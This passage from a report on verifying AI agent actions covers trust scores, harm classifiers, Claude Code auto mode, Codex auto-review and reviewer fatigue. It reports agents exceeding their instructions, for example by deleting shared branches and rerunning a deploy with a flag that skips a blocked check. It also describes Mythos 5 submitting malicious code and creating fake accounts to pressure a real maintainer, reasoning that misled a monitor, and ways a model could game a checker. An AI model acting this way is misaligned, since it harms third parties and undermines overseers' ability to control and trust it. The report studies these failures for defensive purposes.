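| Retail, original | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen3-Thinking, the weakest of the three on the corrected tasks, gained the most. Its 20-point rise on the corrected airline tasks is about 30 more successes in 150 runs, too many to be due to chance. GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only three on the corrected ones, or about five more successes. One likely reason is that 31 of the 50 original airline instructions were too vague. A confirmation gives the simulated customer another chance to supply a missing detail, which helps less when the instructions have been clarified.

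Cuadron and colleagues also tested reflection and confirmation separately with Qwen3-Thinking, keeping context cleaning on throughout. On the corrected airline tasks, reflection alone raised success from 58.0% to 68.0%, confirmation alone to 68.7%, and both together to 78.7%. In retail, each alone reached about 80.5% and the combination reached 77.7%, a difference that could be chance. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, has no customer to ask for confirmation, so SABER could use only reflection there, and success rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

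The reflection results are more relevant to self-checking because the model receives only rules it already had. Confirmation brings in the customer, who knows things no scorer can work out, but a real customer may approve a summary without reading it. The researchers did not measure SABER's cost or running time.

### Which errors a selective check misses

Checking fewer messages makes a better judge affordable. If Sonnet scores only the 16% of messages that change data, and flags the same share as before, 1,000 messages cost about $30, the same as when Haiku scores all of them. The program can also stream text and run lookups without delay, because it doesn't check them.

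SABER's regression gives this approach only limited support. Each mismatch in mutating actions cut the odds of success by more than half, while non-mutating mismatches hardly mattered. But the regression only counts calls, so a refund for the wrong amount or a lookup of the wrong order doesn't register as a mismatch. The results therefore show that an extra or missing lookup does little harm, but they don't test whether a wrong lookup does.

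The counts also combine missing actions with unwanted ones. If an agent misreads the policy and tells a customer that a valid return is too late, it never proposes a refund, so a check on refunds can't catch the error. Some of the failures in the regression may be like this.

Early lookups cause a subtler problem. Suppose a customer wants a refund for "the jacket I just sent back" and has returned two jackets this month. The agent looks up the older order by mistake. When it proposes the refund, the order exists, the return has arrived and the amount matches the record. Code that compares the call with that record will approve it. A model judge may approve it too, unless it rereads the customer's request and checks for another order.

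A confirmation can catch this mistake if it includes something the customer will recognise. "Refund $80 for the blue jacket from your March 3 order?" gives the customer a chance to object, while "Refund order 4821?" probably doesn't. The program can also treat as risky the few lookups that determine which customer, order or booking the rest of the conversation is about. If a search returns several matches, code can require the agent to ask which one the customer means before continuing.

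Cleanlab's guide suggests scoring either every output or only the agent's final response to the user. Scoring only the final response requires fewer checks and suits an agent that only answers questions, but an agent that issues refunds will already have sent the money by the time that response is scored. A reasonable compromise is to run code checks on every call and have a model score mutating actions, lookups that identify a record, and text that refuses a request or promises something.

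### Self-checks that were not worth the cost

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, provide an unusually detailed record of self-checks that didn't work. Vestrum is a program that improves the software around an existing agent. It reads records of failed runs, proposes changes such as new checks or reference notes, tries them on a few development tasks and keeps those that help enough. On Terminal-Bench 4 Hard, a set of difficult software tasks with hidden tests, it started from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. These are some of the checks it tried and did not keep:

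| Check | Cost or tokens, relative to no check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes and grades its own tests before a fix | 1.3× | No different from Claude Code |
| Agent checks each requirement itself | 1.9× | Gains on two tasks, new failures elsewhere |
| Separate model call reviews the finished work | 2.1× | No hidden test newly passed, one new failure |
| Auditor with tools runs difficult cases | 3.2× | One task improved, no clear change over six |
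| Adversary writes tests meant to break the code | 18–43× | Two tasks improved |

The agent's own tests tended to repeat its mistakes. Some calculated the expected answer with the same formula as the code, and when a test failed, the agent sometimes concluded that the test was wrong. The separate reviewer found real bugs, but fixing them did not increase the number of hidden tests that passed.

Checking every finished answer did more harm than good on two tests of memory for long records and conversations. One auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, fixing five and breaking nine. Another changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse, in three cases by replacing a correct answer with a hedge. A more cautious auditor ran only on questions about counts and states, and kept the draft unless the record contradicted it. It fixed six answers and broke four.

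The checks that Vestrum kept ran earlier in the agent's work. One compared each note with its source when the agent saved it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined in development. When Parashar and colleagues later switched off the retained checks in two of the finished systems, scores fell from 70.8 to 64.1 on a task about discovering hidden rules and from 75.1% to 73.2% on questions about long conversations. In both cases the checks accounted for roughly half of the improvement over the original system.

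An early check can still fail. One that required more evidence before the agent committed to a rule held back every development run and lowered the score by ten points. On Terminal-Bench, the final system cost 1.03 times as much as Claude Code and raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7% to 70.3%. Checking may have contributed little to that gain, because the system's only check had nothing to block during development, and the other changes gave the agent procedures for common repairs.

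The individual comparisons are small, and some used weak models such as GPT-4o mini. Vestrum was also biased against expensive checks, since on Terminal-Bench it rejected any change that raised the cost by half or more. The expensive checks that improved results on some tasks might be worth the money where a mistake would be serious.

### A check or a stronger model

An operator could spend the money for checking on a better agent model instead. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.2 costs four times as much. Having Sonnet score every Sonnet message multiplies the bill by 2.2, so switching the agent to Opus and skipping the check would cost slightly less. Adding eight Sonnet samples to each score costs more than twice as much as switching to Fable.

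A small scorer is harder to beat on price. In the earlier example, the comparison rule produced 6.75 more right messages per 1,000 for an extra $4.59, or 68 cents per additional right message. Opus would add $25 per 1,000 messages, so to match that price it would have to get right about 37 of the 50 messages that Sonnet gets wrong. If it got only ten of them right, each would still cost only $2.50. When a wrong refund costs $50, the better choice is the option that leaves fewer errors, even if each correction costs more.

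A stronger model can also avoid errors in messages that a selective check skips, such as a wrong lookup or a mistaken refusal, and its text doesn't have to be held back for scoring. But it can't stop its own mistakes, and the operator may need a record that something other than the agent approved each refund.

SABER's results allow an indirect comparison between adding a safeguard and using a stronger model. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking with SABER succeeded 78.2% of the time and GPT-5 without it 78.9%. In retail, the figures were 77.7% and 81.4%. SABER brought the weaker model close to the stronger one, but part of the improvement came from asking the customer, and Cuadron and colleagues give no costs. Parashar and colleagues did not compare their checks with repeated attempts on the same budget, but they list that among their next experiments.

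An operator can compare adding a check with switching to a stronger agent by running the current agent with the check and the stronger agent without it on the same tasks, several times each. The results should include the cost and waiting time per conversation as well as the success rate. The operator should also test the stronger agent with the check, because it may benefit less. On the corrected airline tasks, SABER added 20 points to Qwen3-Thinking's score but only three to GPT-5's.

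## What the check does and does not do for safety

A trust score estimates whether a message is correct, not how much damage it would do. In customer service, an incorrect message is often also a harmful one. For example, a refund to the wrong person breaks the shop's policy and loses money. But when an agent has wide access and its instructions don't mention everything it should leave alone, a message can follow those instructions and still do damage.

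### Competent actions that do harm

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than the user wanted. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code), and it listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. In another, a pre-release check stopped the agent from deploying a program, so it ran the command again with an option that skips the check.

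Both commands are well formed and would probably work, which is what a trust score tends to reward. Suppose Chen and Mueller's formula scores the second command. Of five new attempts, four repeat it and one asks the user first, which counts as a similarity of 0.32. The model twice confirms that the command is correct. The score is

*C* = 0.7 × 0.864 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.90,

well above the threshold of 0.75 in Cleanlab's tutorial. These inputs are invented, but nothing in the formula depends on who else uses the program or whether anyone can reverse the deployment.

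Harmless messages can also score very low, like the mistaken email lookup that scored 0.133 in Cleanlab's tutorial but changed nothing.

A designer could tell the scorer to treat unauthorised actions as incorrect. That helps, but it combines doubt and danger in one number. A score of 0.6 could mean a lookup that is probably pointless or a deletion that is probably fine, and the program should respond differently to each. *AgentBouncer* (2026) separates the two judgments. It intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program sends to the operating system, and a model judges both whether the task needs the operation and whether it is safe. This makes it possible to block one harmful operation inside a tool call and let the others proceed.

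### Checks that look for harm

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program, released in May 2026, that gives every proposed action one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a person or a second set of rules. The verdicts come mainly from 170 written rules. The program also tracks the order of actions, because reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending data to a website may each look routine alone. For some dangerous commands, it suggests a safer version, such as letting other users read a file but not change it.

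AgentTrust's rules gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios and 96.7% of another 630, which included disguised commands. Neither figure measures how well AgentTrust would handle new actions, because Yang personally labelled the first set and, when the second set exposed a missing rule, added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper also reports 95.4% for the second set in a separate comparison.

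Yang also tested a version in which a model, DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, gives a second opinion on everything the rules don't block. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Scenarios | Check | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Rules | 7 of 129 | 3 of 133 | 95.0% |
| 300 | Rules and model | 1 of 129 | 12 of 133 | 88.0% |
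| 630 | Rules | 22 of 344 | 4 of 188 | 95.4% |
| 630 | Rules and model | 1 of 344 | 9 of 188 | 90.5% |

Accuracy fell in both tests, although the model caught nearly all the dangerous actions that the rules had missed. On the first set, more than half of the new errors came from the model treating actions labelled "warn" more severely. Accuracy counts an overcautious verdict on a minor action the same as a missed deletion, so operators should look at the two kinds of error separately.

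*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, March 2026) tested how far confidence alone can reduce harm. TrustBench adjusts an agent's stated confidence according to its past performance, then adds checks specific to the field, such as whether medical advice cites a recognised source and whether the information is current. Adjusted confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Adding the other checks cut them to about 10–13% of the original number, which is the source of the advertised 87% reduction.

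This result supports asking about harm separately, but the test doesn't fully separate harm from error. It used sets of questions about medicine, finance and common misconceptions, and counted false statements in the last set as harmful. The test also started with actions already identified as harmful, so a program that blocked everything would have achieved a 100% reduction. Sharma and colleagues describe wrongly blocked actions as rare but give no figure.

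### Reviewers in coding agents

Coding agents used to ask the user before running most commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For most other actions, the classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that verdict is "block", it reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic reports these error rates:

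| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

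In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. To judge harm, the classifier therefore also has to judge whether the user consented, which is as hard here as when a customer gives a vague "fine".

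OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which comes from real sessions.

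The two reviewers see different material. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It doesn't receive tool results either. When Anthropic included both the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer typically sees the agent's updates and the tool outputs.

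Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a record from one it made up. A refund check needs the order record for the same reason. A shop could sensibly give the judge the records and the customer's words but withhold the agent's explanation of why the refund is justified.

A classifier can't stop an action it never reviews. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios, with a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The account is second-hand and the cases were meant to be unclear, so the 81% is a poor guide to everyday use. But the test shows that editing a file can be as consequential as running a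 command.

### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI told the legal news service Out-Law that a human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it.

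In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's work so far, like those that long-running agents use to save space, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

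With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements included. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people.

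The result suggests that a model can judge an action correctly when that is its only task and still ignore the same considerations while pursuing a goal. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. A separate check would assess harm every time. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for using a separate reviewer: an agent trained to complete tasks may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle.

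The experiment doesn't show that a separate check would have stopped the attack. The researchers recorded the model's answers without using them to block anything, and they didn't measure how often the model would call a harmless action harmful. The gap also depended on the question. It was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 usually answered correctly only after the researchers had added information. In the version closest to the real incident, it would probably have answered the same question incorrectly. The original summary had called real people "personas", which the researchers corrected before any of these tests. A judge that relies on the agent's summary can repeat the summary's mistakes. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task. Like self-attribution bias, this is a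 reason to ask the question in a fresh request, with the original records attached.

The agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic found that, in one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public Python software library. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

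Some newer models behaved better. In a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

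### After a safety fault

Regeneration suits quality faults such as a wrong booking code. If a command would delete another team's work, regenerating it may produce a different way of doing the same thing, which the check could then miss. At Anthropic's 17% miss rate, the check would let through at least one of three such attempts about 43% of the time, assuming its verdicts are independent.

Cleanlab's loop would be worse still, since it always runs one of two flagged messages. The program should therefore handle safety verdicts separately. It should hold back any action judged unsafe, whatever its trust score, and hand the case to a person if the task can't continue without that action. The safety check also has to examine every regenerated message, because a rewrite that fixes a quality fault can introduce a harmful action.

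Anthropic and OpenAI use a milder rule. They block the action, tell the agent why and let it look for a safer way to continue. Anthropic also instructs its agent not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and escalates to the user. The rule is lenient because false alarms add up. If the first refusal ended the session, a false alarm rate of just 0.4% per action would cut short more than half of sessions with 200 checked actions in which the agent did nothing wrong.

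It makes sense for an agent to keep trying when there is a safer way to do the task. For example, if an upload fails, the agent can ask where else to put the file. A shop has less reason to let its agent keep trying to refund the wrong customer, because there is no safer way to do that.

### Keeping the rejected drafts

When a pipeline replaces a message, the conversation contains only the replacement, so someone who reads it later can't tell that the agent first tried, for example, to refund the wrong card. The program should save each rejected draft in a log, along with its scores, the reason for the rejection and whatever ran instead. The log should be separate from the agent's context, because Gumaan found that a failed call in the context can make a small model repeat it.

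AISI's broader test shows why attempts matter as well as outcomes. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did not, their reasoning was mainly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Outcomes alone would not distinguish these cases, but a model that stopped because of an obstacle may well attack once the obstacle is gone.

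Rejected drafts are also useful test cases. Anthropic built its set of 52 overeager actions from refused and flagged actions, and a shop could collect its own the same way. The drafts may contain private details that the pipeline kept from reaching a customer, so the operator should restrict who can read them.

### Keeping the score out of training

An operator with thousands of scored messages might want to train the agent to earn higher scores. This risks teaching the agent to write whatever the scorer rates highly, even when the scorer is wrong.

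Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a month, and the check blocks 83 and misses 17. If training teaches the agent to avoid only what the check blocks, it stops attempting the 83 and continues with the 17. The same amount of harm gets through, but the log no longer contains any refusals. If the agent instead replaces some of the 83 with actions that the check misses, harm increases and the log still contains no refusals.

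The score can also affect training indirectly. If an operator trains the agent on conversations from the pipeline, the agent learns from messages the scorer selected. Rewriting the agent's instructions until refusals become rare has a similar effect.

The evidence for this danger is suggestive. In the essay-editing experiment described earlier, a model's scores and human ratings could diverge without any training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish the task, but they did not have enough information about the training to test this. An operator who wants to train an agent for safety can use human labels or a different verifier, and keep the verifier that checks the live agent out of training.

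### How attention fades

People are unreliable reviewers when they have to approve many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study that a research vendor ran with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, says it introduced its own automatic reviewer partly because people stop reading repeated prompts carefully.

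The study measured fatigue, not trust in a verifier. Still, a person who knows a model has already approved an action has less reason to read it closely, and an employee who handles escalated cases may assume that the cases that weren't escalated are fine.

Asking people for approval less often may help them pay attention. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must come from plans giving people more to disagree with, but the plan rejections show that users don't approve everything by reflex. An operator can also measure reviewers' attention by occasionally putting a known bad message into the review queue, with safeguards so that it can never run.

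### The case for an imperfect check

A check with all these faults can still prevent many accidents. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers weren't working on their own code. People whose own code was at risk might do better, but they would have to do far better to match auto mode.

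Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also describes accidents that auto mode prevented inside the company, including one in which the agent had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

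A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so for many users the alternative is no check at all. A check that misses 17% of dangerous actions still stops the other 83%. An operator who trusts the check may give the agent more freedom, which may lead to more dangerous attempts, but these would have to rise almost sixfold before as many got through as without the check. This calculation leaves out that the extra freedom could also make each accident worse.

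The case for checking messages is strongest when the harm would be accidental. Someone trying to mislead a verifier can probably get more past it than figures from ordinary use suggest. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be less safe for people who already read every command carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.
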